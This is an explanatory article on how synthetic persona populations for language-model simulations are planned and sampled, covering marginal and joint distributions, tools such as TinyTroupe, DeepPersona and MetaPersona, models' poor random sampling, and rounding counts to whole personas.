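# Synthetic persona populations: how demographic sampling plans are built and flattened, and what is lost

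## What a synthetic persona population is and how one is made

A synthetic persona population is a set of invented people that stands for a larger group, called the target population. The target population can be real or imagined, and might be the adults of a country or the customers of an airline. Each member of the set is a persona, a written profile that a researcher gives to a language model with the instruction to play or describe that person. The main attraction of personas is that they are easier to get than detailed profiles of real people, which require long surveys, money and compliance with privacy rules, and often still lack people's tastes and beliefs.

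Profiles vary widely in length. *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) includes a medium-length profile of a 27-year-old man of Chinese ancestry, born in the United States, who has a bachelor's degree from Columbia University and earns $185,000 as a data analyst in Manhattan. He is liberal, an atheist and single. He scores 4.2 for openness on the Big Five, a standard model of personality with five traits, and he taps his feet when he concentrates. A census table can supply an age, a sex and a race, but a detail like the foot-tapping has to come from the language model. Many methods work roughly this way, with a plan fixing a few attributes for each person and the model inventing the rest.

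### What people use them for

In a simulated survey, the researcher shows the model one persona and one question, records the answer, and repeats this for every persona in the set. Political scientists call the combined answers a silicon sample. Li and colleagues drew 1,000 personas for each US state and had models answer multiple-choice questions as each of them. In *Polling Without People*, Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues (2026) asked whether silicon samples could mimic the human respondents in polls before the 2026 US midterm elections. Political campaigns have a related interest in simulated focus groups. *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026) describes groups of hundreds or even thousands of synthetic voters who differ in age, ethnicity, region and religion. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, treats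 synthetic sampling as an emerging method and compares it with high-quality polls of real people.

Product research uses much the same method, but asks about a product instead of a political question. In *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings*, Maier, Rismal and colleagues (2025) gave models a consumer's demographic attributes and an image of a proposed personal care product, then asked how likely that consumer was to buy it. The models answered in a sentence or two, and the researchers converted each answer into a rating from 1 to 5 by measuring how close its wording was to five reference statements, one for each point on the scale. They compared the results with 9,300 human responses from 57 surveys.

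Personas can also act as test users for other AI systems. An airline's customer-service agent, for example, has to handle customers who are curt or leave out necessary information. Simulated customers tend to be polite and forthcoming by default, so an agent can do well with them and then fail with real ones. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) describes a program that writes extra instructions for the simulated customer, starting from four behaviours: terseness, scepticism, frustration and ambiguity. The instructions change the customer's manner but not the task. *ConsistencyAI* (2025) uses personas from a ready-made collection to test whether the facts in several models' answers change depending on who is asking.

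That collection belongs to Nemotron-Personas, a family of persona datasets from the chip company NVIDIA. Developers also use these personas to generate training data. A model asked for 200,000 practice tasks will produce many near-duplicates, and putting a different persona into each request is one way to vary them. According to *NeMo Data Designer* (Greco, Mulepati and colleagues, 2026), the research institute Ai2 used the American set to generate about 220,000 verified instruction records for each training mixture of its Olmo 3 Think models. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) reports that persona datasets for training and evaluation now range from hundreds of thousands to millions of profiles.

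### Marginal, joint and conditional distributions

We need a few terms from statistics to say whether a set of personas resembles its target population. Suppose ten adults live on a street.

| | Degree | No degree | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 40 or over | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| All | 5 | 5 | 10 |

A marginal distribution gives the share of a population that has each value of a single attribute. The name comes from the totals in the margins of a table like this one. For age, the marginal distribution is 40% under 40 and 60% aged 40 or over. For education, it is 50% with a degree and 50% without.

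The joint distribution gives the share of each combination, shown here in the four inner cells. Young graduates make up 30% of the street, young non-graduates 10%, older graduates 20% and older non-graduates 40%.

A conditional distribution gives the shares of one attribute among people who have a particular value of another. Three of the four people under 40 have a degree, so the conditional share of graduates among the young is 75%. In symbols:

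P(degree | under 40) = P(degree and under 40) / P(under 40) = 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75

Among the older residents, two in six (33%) are graduates. The order of the two attributes matters, because 75% is the share of graduates among young residents, while the share of young people among graduates is three in five (60%).

Adding up the rows and columns of a joint distribution gives the marginals, but the marginals do not determine the joint distribution. If four of a street's ten residents are young and five are graduates, the number of young graduates could be anything from zero to four. A common way to estimate it is to multiply the marginals, so 40% young times 50% graduates gives 20%, or two young graduates. This is correct only if the attributes are independent, meaning that the share of graduates is the same in both age groups. On this street the shares differ, and the estimate misses one of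 the three young graduates.

The gap matters because a persona combines age, schooling, job and income in one person. Li and colleagues point out that published census figures are mostly marginal, meaning they give the distribution of each attribute separately. A program that draws each attribute separately from such figures can produce somebody who earns $500,000 a year and cannot afford health insurance, though hardly any Americans fit both descriptions. A persona set can match official statistics on each attribute and still get the combinations wrong, as Bae (2026) states in the title *Marginal Alignment Does Not Guarantee Joint-Distribution Fidelity*.

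### Real proportions and the range of possible people

Matching the joint distribution is the right aim for some uses and the wrong one for others. Paglieri, Cross and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Generators*, a paper from Google DeepMind, separate two goals. Density matching means giving each sort of person the same share of the persona set as of the target population. Support coverage, or simply coverage, means including as much as possible of the range of people who could exist, whatever their real frequency. ("Support" is the mathematical word for the set of values that can occur at all.)

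If 1% of an app's users behave in some unusual way and a researcher draws 25 personas at random in the true proportions, the chance that none of them belongs to this group is 0.99 to the power of 25, or about 78%. This hardly matters for a survey, since the missing 1% can shift the result of a yes-or-no question by at most about one percentage point. But it may matter a lot for a stress test, because a test population without such users can make a product look more robust than it is. Paglieri and colleagues argue that critical failures in stress tests often come from rare users with extreme behaviour, and that the absence of these users barely affects density matching because their share is so small.

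If a set has one persona of every kind, the rarest kind counts as much as the most common, so a plain average over the set is a poor guide to the target population. The usual fix is to give each persona a weight, a number that sets how much it counts when the results are added up. Paglieri and colleagues suggest a similar fix, in which users re-sample a set that covers the full range to match the proportions they need. They would still have to get those proportions from somewhere else. Neither method can add a kind of person who is missing from the set.

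Researchers sometimes aim for less than either goal when the set is small. The study of opinion diversity in *More Is Not More* (2026) used 20 American personas, 11 women and 9 men, aged 21 to 71 and drawn from all four US census regions and five categories of race and ethnicity. Its stated goal is "plausible variation" in attributes that earlier research had linked to people's opinions, and it does not claim that a set of this size is demographically representative.

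### TinyTroupe's five steps

TinyTroupe (Salem, Sim and colleagues, 2025) is an open-source Python library from Microsoft for simulating people with language models. Because detailed profiles are tedious to write by hand, it includes a component called a factory, which generates them in five steps. The user first describes the population in ordinary language. A language model then uses the description to produce sampling dimensions, which are the attributes on which the personas should differ, such as age or education, each with its possible values. The third step is a sampling plan, which lists combinations of one value from every dimension and the number of personas wanted for each. Statisticians call a combination, such as "under 35, degree, urban", a cell. The factory then flattens the plan into a list with one entry per persona, so a combination with three personas takes up three entries.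 In the last step, expansion, the language model writes a full persona from each entry.

The description can be quite loose. For market research in the United States, Salem and colleagues asked for "a uniform random representative sample of people from the American population" and for fine-grained detail. The finished profiles are much more specific. One sample profile describes Oscar, a 30-year-old German architect who studied at the Technical University of Munich, and lists his career goals, personal style and a rating for each Big Five trait. These details affect a persona's later answers. When the researchers offered a quiet luxury beach holiday to Natalie Reed, a simulated urban planner, she turned it down because she preferred adventurous trips in nature.

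Salem and colleagues call the simulations "approximations of reality, best understood as imaginative exercises", and say that a simulation can only be as realistic as the language model underneath it. On Microsoft's *TinyTroupe* project page, the developers advise people to use the outputs for insight and "not for direct decision-making". That standard is reasonable for brainstorming, where a persona is useful if it prompts a good idea. It fits less well with a request for a representative sample, because reporting that 14 of 20 personas liked a product is a claim about proportions, which depends on who the 20 are.

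### A region in twenty personas

In an invented example, a planner wants 20 personas to represent a region's adults and knows the following about those adults.

| Attribute | Value | Share of adults | Share of 20 personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Under 35 | 30% | 6 |
| | 35 to 64 | 50% | 10 |
| | 65 or over | 20% | 4 |
| Education | Degree | 40% | 8 |
| | No degree | 60% | 12 |
| Place | Urban | 80% | 16 |
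| | Rural | 20% | 4 |

The planner does not have to round, because every share of 20 personas is a whole number. Three age groups, two education levels and two types of place make 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 combinations, so each combination has fewer than two personas on average.

All the figures in the table are marginal, so they don't show whether older people in the region are less likely to have a degree, or whether graduates tend to live in the towns. The planner could make the four oldest personas rural non-graduates and give the eight degrees to younger townspeople, or could make the four oldest urban graduates. Both sets would match every line of the table, but a survey about bus services or hospital closures might well produce different results in each.

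Three things can go wrong between this description and the finished personas. The proportions can be wrong, as when 13 of the 20 have degrees, or when the number of degrees is right but they go to the wrong people. Some kinds of people can be missing. For example, the region may have rural graduates over 65 while the set has none. The personas can also be too similar. Four people over 65 satisfy the plan even if all four are cheerful retired teachers who like gardening. Real people who share an age group, a level of education and a type of place still differ in income, temperament, politics and much else. Statisticians call these differences within-group variation, and a plan with only three dimensions leaves all of it to the language model.

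## Choosing the dimensions from a written description

Given a phrase like "adults in the region", the language model in TinyTroupe's factory might return age and education as sampling dimensions, with three age groups and two levels of education. The user didn't mention education or specify where to divide the age groups, so the model has to supply both. Salem and colleagues ran all their experiments on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model now far behind the best, and another model could return a different list.

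The wording of the request matters too. *Using AI for User Representation* (2025), an analysis of 83 persona prompts from the research literature, notes that there are almost endless ways to ask a model for personas. A very short request can leave the population unclear. One of Microsoft's code examples for TinyTroupe uses the description "A hospital in São Paulo," which could mean the doctors, all the staff, or everybody in the building, including patients. Medical specialty would be a useful dimension for doctors but not for patients. The ambiguity is harmless in Microsoft's example, which then requests a single Brazilian doctor who loves pets and nature, but it would matter for a population of 200.

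### What "uniform" and "representative" mean

Salem and colleagues asked the model for "a uniform random representative sample" of Americans. In statistics, a uniform random sample gives every person the same chance of selection. Common kinds of people then turn up more often than rare ones, so the sample is also representative on average. But the model has no list of Americans to draw from. It works with categories, and a uniform distribution over categories gives common and rare ones the same share.

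In the invented region, a representative set of 20 personas has four rural members, while a set with equal shares has ten. Equal shares also depend on how the model divides the groups. With three age groups, people aged 65 or over get a third of the personas. If the model splits that group into 65 to 74, 75 to 84 and 85 or over, there are five age groups, and older people get three fifths of the personas, or 12 out of 20. In a representative set, older people get four personas however the model divides them.

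The word "random" causes a smaller problem, because a plan that fixes the number of rural people at four isn't a random sample. A random draw of 20 adults from the region would contain exactly four rural people only about 22% of the time. For a small set, fixing the number is usually better. A clearer request would leave out "uniform" and "random", list the attributes that matter, and tell the model to match the shares in a particular census or survey.

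### Which attributes, and how many values

The right attributes depend on what the personas are for. When Salem and colleagues tested the quiet luxury holiday, they made separate American populations of singles, couples without children, and families with children, because they expected the groups to differ. Families largely rejected the adult-oriented holiday, while the other two groups liked it. If they had left parenthood out of the dimensions, the language model would have determined who had children as it wrote each persona, and the overall share of people who liked the holiday would have depended on how many parents it happened to generate.

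Including every attribute that might matter isn't practical, because each one multiplies the number of combinations. Six attributes with five values each make 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations, and the American factory's population of 30 could cover at most 0.2% of them. TinyTroupe lets the user list extra characteristics outside the sampling plan. This avoids the multiplication, but the plan then doesn't set how many personas have them.

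Broad categories reduce the number of combinations but lose detail. PersonaGym's *Tutorial 2*, part of the documentation for a persona-generation toolkit, has six age bands, and the last is "60p", for 60 and over. The plan has a single count for that band, which includes both a 61-year-old accountant and a 95-year-old in a nursing home. The band before it runs from 45 to 60, so a 60-year-old fits in both. The 18 to 24 band covers seven years of age and the 45 to 60 band covers sixteen, so a program that draws every band equally often will produce too many young adults.

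Values can be single words or longer descriptions. "Rural" is easy to count and to compare with a census, but it leaves the model to fill in what rural life looks like. "Runs a struggling dairy farm an hour from the nearest town" gives the model more detail. But it also sets occupation, income and place at once, so no census table gives the share of people who fit it, and it conflicts with "teacher" if occupation is a separate dimension. Short values that copy the census categories are safer for a survey. Longer ones are more useful when the aim is coverage, because the attributes, which Paglieri and colleagues call diversity axes, don't have to match official statistics.

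### Values that are not on the list

If a dimension leaves out a value, no persona will have that value, however many are drawn. USAFacts' *Population articles* reports 745,652 homeless people in the United States in January 2025, about 0.2% of the population. If a housing dimension has only the values "owns" and "rents", a set of 20,000 American personas will have no homeless members, though a representative set would have about 44.

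Survey researchers call this problem coverage error, which is a mismatch between the target population and the frame population, the people whom a survey could select. "Coverage" has a narrower meaning here than it does for a persona set. The best-known case is the 1936 poll by the *Literary Digest*, an American magazine, which wrongly predicted that Franklin Roosevelt would lose the presidential election. Bit by Bit's *Representation* explains that the magazine tried to contact everybody in its frame, so the poll had no sampling error, but coverage error still biased the result. DS100's *Sampling*, a chapter from a data science course, makes the general point that a huge sample doesn't fix a bad sampling method.

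The same chapter gives the frame of the Gallup Poll, which consists of civilian adults outside institutions who live in households with telephones in the continental United States. It is easy to see that this leaves out prisoners, soldiers and everybody in Hawaii. A list of dimensions also leaves people out, but they are much easier to overlook.

Leaving a value out of a dimension can exclude people more completely than leaving out the whole dimension. If no dimension covers housing, the model may still write a homeless persona when it expands an entry, though the plan doesn't control how often this happens. If a housing dimension offers only "owns" and "rents", every entry rules out a homeless persona.

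Adding "other" gives the missing people a place, but the model then has to fill in their circumstances, so it is better to name the more common cases first, such as living in a shelter or staying with relatives. The list also needs "none" for anything people can lack, such as a religion or a job. Leaving the value blank is a poor substitute, because a later step will fill it in. PersonaGym marks some attributes as optional, and with its example settings a persona gets about 70% of them. In PersonaGym's *Custom Persona Example*, the code then gives any persona without an industry the value "technology". If the sampler chooses evenly among five industries, 20% of personas should work in technology, but the default raises that share to 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.20 = 44%.

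### Lists written by hand

A developer can write a fixed list of dimensions, or schema, once instead of asking a model for them. PersonaGym keeps its schema in a text file, and a user can add an attribute with a few lines. R Documentation's *Synthetic Sample of US population* describes a larger schema of 40 variables for a dataset of 20,000 invented Americans. The variables include household size, citizenship, weekly working hours and whether those hours vary. Anybody can read such a list and find its gaps. In this one, age stops at 85, and the gender variable records biological sex, so it can't show a gender identity that differs from that sex.

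A fixed schema guarantees only that the fields exist. NVIDIA's *Person Sampling in Data Designer* describes two ways to fill them. For quick tests, a program called Faker supplies random personal details that aren't meant to be demographically realistic. The Nemotron-Personas datasets supply demographically accurate details.

The main weakness is that the list doesn't change with the question. One example in PersonaGym's tutorial has five roles (student, researcher, software engineer, data scientist and product manager). These are plausible users of a coding assistant, but a survey about pensions that used them would include no pensioners. *MetaPersona* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which the usual persona variables explained less than 10% of the variation in how people annotated data. Adding more variables of the same kind might not raise that figure much.

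### DeepPersona's taxonomy

In *DEEPPERSONA*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tried to collect nearly every attribute that could describe a person. They started with about 64,000 chatbot dialogues, because people reveal a lot about themselves when asking for help. GPT-4.1-mini picked out 62,224 question-and-answer pairs in which personal information could improve the answer. The researchers chose 12 top-level categories by hand, such as health, core values and media consumption, and the model arranged the attributes from each pair under these, as in lifestyle → food preference → vegan. They stopped at about three levels because deeper branches ended in trivia, like a particular shoe from 2019. The model also merged attributes it rated more than 70% similar, and a filter removed those that were redundant or didn't describe a person. The finished taxonomy has 8,496 nodes.

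Each persona gets roughly 200 attributes, one after another. The user supplies a few anchors, such as age 35 and occupation nurse, and the program then repeats two choices:

P(persona) = product over all steps i of P(attribute i | anchors, profile so far, taxonomy) × P(value i | attribute i, anchors, profile so far)

The first factor is the choice of an attribute, and the second is the choice of its value. Because the model's input includes the profile built so far, a nurse who works night shifts and has two small children should get different exercise habits from a nurse who swims competitively.

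The program fixes a core first. It draws attributes such as age, gender, occupation and location from prepared tables, because language models tend to fall back on the majority culture. The model then writes the person's values and attitude to life, followed by one to three life stories, and infers hobbies from the stories. Next, the program measures how close each remaining attribute is in meaning to the core, sorts these attributes into near, middle and far thirds, and samples from the thirds in the ratio 5:3:2. Out of 100 sampled attributes, 50 would be closely related to the core and 20 only distantly. The distant ones give the nurse some traits that have nothing to do with nursing. The program selects the individual attributes by a random walk through the taxonomy that favors rarer branches.

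The resulting profiles are long and varied, but their proportions are not necessarily realistic. For example, the code gives each person a positive, negative or neutral value system with equal probability, so about a third of any population will have a negative one, whether the personas are meant to be Kenyan or German.

Wang and colleagues also compared the taxonomy with attributes that a language model had generated itself. They gave a model each persona and a request, such as planning a two-week holiday for under $5,000, and GPT-4.1 scored the answers from 1 to 5 on ten criteria. The scores average 4.41 with the taxonomy and 3.89 with the model's own attributes. However, according to the caption, GPT-4.1-mini wrote the answers, while the taxonomy's scores are identical to those the paper reports elsewhere for the larger GPT-4.1. The paper's scores for the taxonomy with GPT-4.1-mini average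 3.90, almost the same as for the model's own attributes, and are lower on six of the ten criteria. The taxonomy's advantage therefore disappears unless the caption is wrong and GPT-4.1 wrote both sets of answers.

Good holiday advice doesn't show that a simulated population is realistic. A more relevant test compared simulated answers from six countries, 100 per country, with the World Values Survey, an international survey of people's beliefs. On a measure where 0 means identical distributions and 1 is the largest possible gap, DeepPersona scored 0.331 for the United States. OpenCharacter, an earlier method with shorter profiles, scored 0.365, and a prompt with only cultural information scored 0.580. Most of the improvement over that prompt seems to come from having any detailed persona. When the researchers repeated the German test with the model DeepSeek-V3, OpenCharacter came closer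 than DeepPersona to the real answers on three of four measures.

More attributes don't always help. In the personalised-advice test, most scores peaked at 200 to 250 attributes and fell at 300. The taxonomy also reflects the dialogues it was built from. A single dataset supplied 60,000 of them, and attributes that people rarely discuss with a chatbot may be missing. The selection also doesn't depend on the research question, so a persona for a study of misinformation could have 200 attributes, none of which affects whether somebody believes a false headline.

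### MetaPersona's dependency graphs

Ye and colleagues start from the question instead. They built a database of 11,638 studies of human subjects, all published in leading journals after 2000 and cited at least 20 times. The studies come from six fields, including psychology, economics and political science. They used GPT-5.2 to record the variables from each study's title and abstract, along with the relationships between them and a rough shape for each variable's distribution, such as bell-shaped or skewed. For example, the entry for one American experiment with 768 people records that anger and anxiety change how party loyalty affects belief in false political claims.

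To make a population, a researcher enters a task and some keywords. The program ranks the studies by how close they are in meaning to the task, with a small bonus for matching keywords, and keeps the top 100. A language model rates these for relevance, and the 20 highest-rated remain. Their findings go into a dependency graph, a network in which arrows run from demographic attributes to psychological ones, and from those to the outcome. The model merges different names for similar attributes, so "analytical thinking" and "need for cognition" become one. Each arrow's weight is the number of findings that support it, and a majority vote decides whether its sign is positive or negative.

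The program then scores every psychological attribute z:

score(z) = findings that link demographics to z + findings that link z to the outcome

In the tests, the three attributes with the highest scores were added to the persona. If four findings link age or education to analytical thinking, and six link analytical thinking to belief in misinformation, analytical thinking scores 10. The formula counts findings without weighting them by strength, so a popular research topic can outscore a better predictor that few people have studied. An attribute with nine links to demographics and one to the outcome would also score 10, though it is probably a much weaker predictor of the outcome.

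A statistical method called a Gaussian copula generates the values. For each person, it draws correlated random numbers, converts each to a percentile, and looks up the value at that percentile in the attribute's distribution. Related attributes then tend to be high or low together, while each keeps its own distribution. Each person's demographics also shift their values. Because the model doesn't write the personas one by one, 1,000 of them cost about $0.16, compared with $2.27 when a model infers every person's attributes.

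For comparison, Ye and colleagues had a language model name the three most relevant attributes for each task and infer their values from a person's demographics. They tested both methods on a task in which people judge whether 20 headlines are real, a survey question about whether governments should reduce income differences, and a survey of software developers' views on AI tools. Every persona had the demographics of a real respondent. The table shows the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance the simulated answers would have to move along the scale to match the distribution of real ones. Lower is better, and the figures can be compared only within a task.

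| Task | Model | Demographics only | Attributes picked by a model | MetaPersona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | GPT-5.2 | 0.248 | 0.257 | 0.118 |
| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.153 | 0.151 | 0.065 |
| | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.225 | 0.257 | 0.045 |
| Income differences | GPT-5.2 | 0.583 | 0.570 | 0.642 |
| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.416 | 0.360 | 0.524 |
| | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.630 | 0.774 | 0.364 |
| AI tools | GPT-5.2 | 0.808 | 0.871 | 0.616 |
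| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.931 | 0.736 | 0.763 |
| | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.477 | 0.605 | 0.466 |

Ye and colleagues' method beat attributes chosen by the model itself in six of the nine cases, most clearly on misinformation, but did worse on income differences with two of the three models. The attributes the model chose beat plain demographics in only four of the nine cases. Asking a model which attributes matter, as TinyTroupe does, was therefore no more reliable here than using demographics alone.

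It is hard to say how much of the gain comes from choosing better attributes, because the two methods also assign values differently. For misinformation, both methods chose cognitive reflection, the habit of questioning a tempting first answer. Among the real participants, its correlation with telling real headlines from fake ones was 0.313. MetaPersona came closer to this with GPT-5.2 (0.293, against 0.238 for the model's own version), but the model's own version came closer with DeepSeek-V3.2 (0.423, against 0.052 for MetaPersona). With Claude Haiku 4.5, both correlations were negative.

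The graphs also draw only partly on published evidence. Abstracts rarely give a full distribution or an effect size, so GPT-5.2 supplied the distribution shapes and many of the effect strengths from its own knowledge. When two people checked 100 papers against their full text, they found at least partial support for 94% of the variables and judged 88% of the shapes at least partly plausible. Abstracts tend to report a study's main effects, and the citation rule favours well-known effects.

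Published social science relies heavily on participants from Western countries, many of them students. The database records each study's country and sample, but the formula for the arrows gives a finding about American undergraduates the same weight as one about the target population. A set of personas meant to represent Kenyan farmers could therefore have accurate demographics but largely American psychology. Ye and colleagues advise care with groups for which there is little evidence. A researcher can at least check where the 20 selected studies took place before using the graph.

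## Deciding how many personas each combination gets

Adding four income bands to the invented region's plan would raise its 12 combinations to 48, and then adding five household types would raise them to 240. Ten dimensions with five values each make 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 combinations. A plan for 30 people can fill at most 30 of them, which leaves more than 99.999% empty.

A random sample of 30 real people would also leave almost all combinations empty, so empty combinations aren't a fault in themselves. But a plan needs a rule for choosing which ones to fill. The examples in this section assume that the attributes are independent so that the planner can multiply their shares, though this is rarely true of real people. Rural people aged 65 or over then make up 20% × 20% = 4% of the region's adults, or 0.8 of a person in a set of 20.

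### Ways to fill a plan

The simplest rule is to include every combination once. In the region this gives 12 personas, of whom six are rural and two are both rural and over 65. The rule guarantees that every kind of person on the list appears, but the planner has to weight the results. The one rural graduate over 65 would count for 1.6% of the result, and the one urban non-graduate aged 35 to 64 would count for 24%. The rule also becomes impractical with a few more dimensions.

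A quota fixes in advance how many personas will have a given attribute or combination of attributes. To set quotas for single attributes, the planner can write out 20 age labels (six, ten and four for the three age groups), 20 education labels and 20 place labels. A program then shuffles each list separately and gives the first persona the first label from each list, the second persona the second, and so on. Every attribute total matches its quota, and chance decides the combinations. Four of the 20 personas are over 65 and four are rural, so shuffles produce an average of 4 × 4 / 20 = 0.8 rural people over 65, and 38% of shuffles produce none. Quotas for whole combinations give more control, but most of them come out as fractions.

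Random draws avoid fractions. For each persona, a program picks an age group with probabilities of 30%, 50% and 20%, then picks an education level and a type of place in the same way. NVIDIA's *data_designer.config.sampler_params* documents a sampler of this kind, which draws categories according to the probabilities the user assigns. The drawback is chance error. If a group's share is p and there are N personas, the standard deviation of its count is

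√(N × p × (1 − p))

A fifth of the region's people are rural, so a random set of 20 personas has four rural ones on average, with a standard deviation of 1.8. Anything from two to six would be ordinary. In a set of 2,000, the standard deviation is about 18 personas, or less than one percentage point, so random draws work well for large sets. Rural people over 65 are 4% of the population, and a random set of 20 includes none of them in 0.96²⁰ = 44% of cases.

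The dataset planner in the open-source toolkit from Oumi (2025) draws each attribute independently by default, but a user who knows the true rate of a particular combination can set it. The program stops with an error if the set rates add up to more than 1. If an independent draw happens to match one of the chosen combinations, the program discards it and draws again, which keeps that combination's rate correct on average. Setting these rates can still shift the attribute totals. For example, if the user sets rural people over 65 at 10% and changes nothing else, the rural share rises from 20% to 25%.

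### Plans written by a language model

TinyTroupe uses a language model to write the plan, including the counts. The model's training may supply useful facts about a population that the user hasn't, such as that older people are less likely to have degrees. However, generating the counts as text doesn't guarantee that they add up, and none of the five steps that Salem and colleagues describe checks them.

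A short program should check that every count is a non-negative whole number, that the counts add up to the requested total, and that no combination appears twice. It should also check that each combination has exactly one value from every dimension, spelled as it is in the list of dimensions. A plan can pass all of these tests and still be wrong, as when 13 of the 20 personas have degrees, so the program should also count the personas with each attribute value and compare the totals with target shares that come from somewhere other than the plan. If a plan fails, recalculating the counts in code is safer than asking the model to try again, because the next plan may have a different mistake.

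A model may not follow the proportions it is given. *Failure to Mix* (Yang and Zhang, 2025) tested eight models by telling them to answer "1" with a given probability and "0" otherwise, with 100 separate calls for each probability. With a target of 45%, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "1" in 2% of calls. With a target of 49%, it answered "0" almost every time. All eight models nearly always gave whichever answer was slightly more likely. If the same thing happened with personas, a model that was told 80% of the region's adults were urban, and wrote one person per call, would hardly ever write a rural one.

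Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, ran a broader test with 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and 15 probability distributions. They asked each model for 1,000 values from each distribution, either all in one response or each in a separate call, and tested statistically whether the values could plausibly have come from that distribution. With a single response, the median model passed for 7% of the distributions and the best for 40%. With separate calls, ten of the 11 models failed on every distribution.

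In another test, six models each wrote 1,000 descriptions of a person in a coat, one per call, with the target demographic percentages in the prompt.

| Share of descriptions (%) | Target | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Qwen3-32B | Llama-3.3-70B | Llama-4-Scout | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 50.5 | 25.0 | 39.6 | 70.7 | 68.3 | 97.2 | 78.7 |
| White | 57.5 | 41.8 | 54.5 | 57.2 | 70.5 | 51.3 | 45.0 |
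| Hispanic | 20.0 | 0.0 | 6.0 | 27.1 | 6.5 | 42.9 | 10.3 |
| Black | 12.6 | 24.7 | 10.7 | 10.6 | 6.0 | 1.1 | 15.6 |
| Asian | 6.5 | 33.5 | 28.5 | 4.9 | 17.0 | 4.7 | 29.1 |
| Other | 3.4 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

These errors don't follow the simple pattern that Yang and Zhang found, which would have made nearly everybody a white woman. They also differ from model to model, so a correction for one model wouldn't work for another. But every model nearly or completely missed the smallest group. The heights were also too uniform, with standard deviations between about 1 and 6 cm instead of the target of 10 cm.

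Models can understand a requested probability and still fail to sample from it. According to *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026), a model told that a coin lands heads 70% of the time will report that figure correctly if asked, but the probabilities behind its own answers don't match it. Gu, De and colleagues (2026) found in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, a Google DeepMind paper, that the order of the options can matter too. When they asked for a random choice from "left, right, up, down, fire", "up" came out too often, but when they moved "up" and "down" to the front, the excess shifted to "left" and "right". They also told models to choose one of four servers to inspect, with equal probability. Over 1,024 calls, Gemini 3.5 Flash picked the least-chosen server about 0.1% of the time instead of 25%.

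Some models are closer to random before the training that turns them into assistants. When asked for a digit from 0 to 9, the assistant version of Qwen3-8B put about two thirds of its probability on a single digit, while the original version gave each digit between 5% and 14%. Gu and colleagues suggest that the later training may make the problem much worse.

Writing a plan is easier for a model than making these single draws, because the counts it has already written are in its context and it can adjust later ones to compensate. Yang and Zhang measured this effect on a scale where 1 means always giving the more likely answer and 0 means matching the target. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.50 with two answers per call, 0.25 with three and 0.14 with ten. The number of "1" answers then varied too little between calls. That is a defect in a random sample but not in a plan, which is meant to fix the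 numbers. *Reasoning Under Uncertainty* (2025) reports cases in which samples from larger models matched the target more closely than a true random sampler's, which suggests that the models were filling a quota rather than drawing at random.

Zhao and colleagues' figures for a coin that should land heads 70% of the time indicate the size of the error. When models generated all the flips in a single response, the median model's share of heads was off by about 6 percentage points and the worst model's by 16. In a set of 20 personas, the median model would be off by about one persona and the worst by about three. When each flip was a separate call, seven of the 11 models were off by about 30 points, the same error as always answering "heads". The total number of personas can also be wrong. When Gu and colleagues asked for 1,024 values in one response, models often returned a different number.

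The remedy is to have ordinary code do the drawing and counting. Language models can help write that code, but Gu and colleagues found that supposedly random results repeated when Gemini models wrote and ran a new program for every draw. The programs usually didn't set a seed, the number that determines where a random sequence starts, and the test environment seems to have restarted from the same state each time. Drawing the whole plan in one run avoids this problem. Models can also use a random number supplied to them. When given a number between 0 and 1 and asked to turn it into a digit from 0 to 9, versions of Qwen3 with at least 4 billion parameters produced results that passed a test for randomness.

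### Rounding to whole people

Code that multiplies shares gives an exact number of personas for each combination, but that number is rarely whole. Survey analysts can use fractional weights, but a simulation needs whole people because a quarter of a person cannot exist, as the textbook chapter *Population synthesis* points out. The chapter calls the conversion to whole numbers "integerisation".

The table gives the expected number of personas for each of the region's 12 combinations, with the results of two ways of rounding.

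| Combination | Expected | Ordinary rounding | Largest remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 35, degree, urban | 1.92 | 2 | 2 |
| Under 35, degree, rural | 0.48 | 0 | 0 |
| Under 35, no degree, urban | 2.88 | 3 | 3 |
| Under 35, no degree, rural | 0.72 | 1 | 1 |
| 35 to 64, degree, urban | 3.20 | 3 | 3 |
| 35 to 64, degree, rural | 0.80 | 1 | 1 |
| 35 to 64, no degree, urban | 4.80 | 5 | 5 |
| 35 to 64, no degree, rural | 1.20 | 1 | 1 |
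| 65 or over, degree, urban | 1.28 | 1 | 1 |
| 65 or over, degree, rural | 0.32 | 0 | 0 |
| 65 or over, no degree, urban | 1.92 | 2 | 2 |
| 65 or over, no degree, rural | 0.48 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 20.00 | 19 | 20 |

Ordinary rounding loses the rural people over 65. Their expected number is 0.8, which would round to one, but splitting them by education gives 0.32 and 0.48, which both round to zero. The total falls from 20 to 19, with three people over 65 instead of four, seven graduates instead of eight, and three rural people instead of four. Each extra dimension makes this worse because it divides the same 20 people into smaller fractions. If every expected number is below 0.5, ordinary rounding produces an empty plan.

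#### Largest-remainder rounding

Some electoral systems use this method to share out seats in a parliament. The planner first drops all the fractions, which leaves 13 people in the region's plan. The seven remaining places go to the combinations with the largest fractions. Six go to combinations with fractions from 0.92 down to 0.72, but young rural graduates and rural non-graduates over 65 tie for the last place at 0.48.

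The plan now always has the right number of personas, but the totals for each attribute may still be wrong. If the last place goes to the non-graduate over 65, as in the table, the plan has seven graduates instead of eight. If it goes to the graduate under 35, the plan has seven people under 35 and only three over 65. Giving it to a rural graduate over 65 would make every attribute total correct, but that combination has a fraction of only 0.32.

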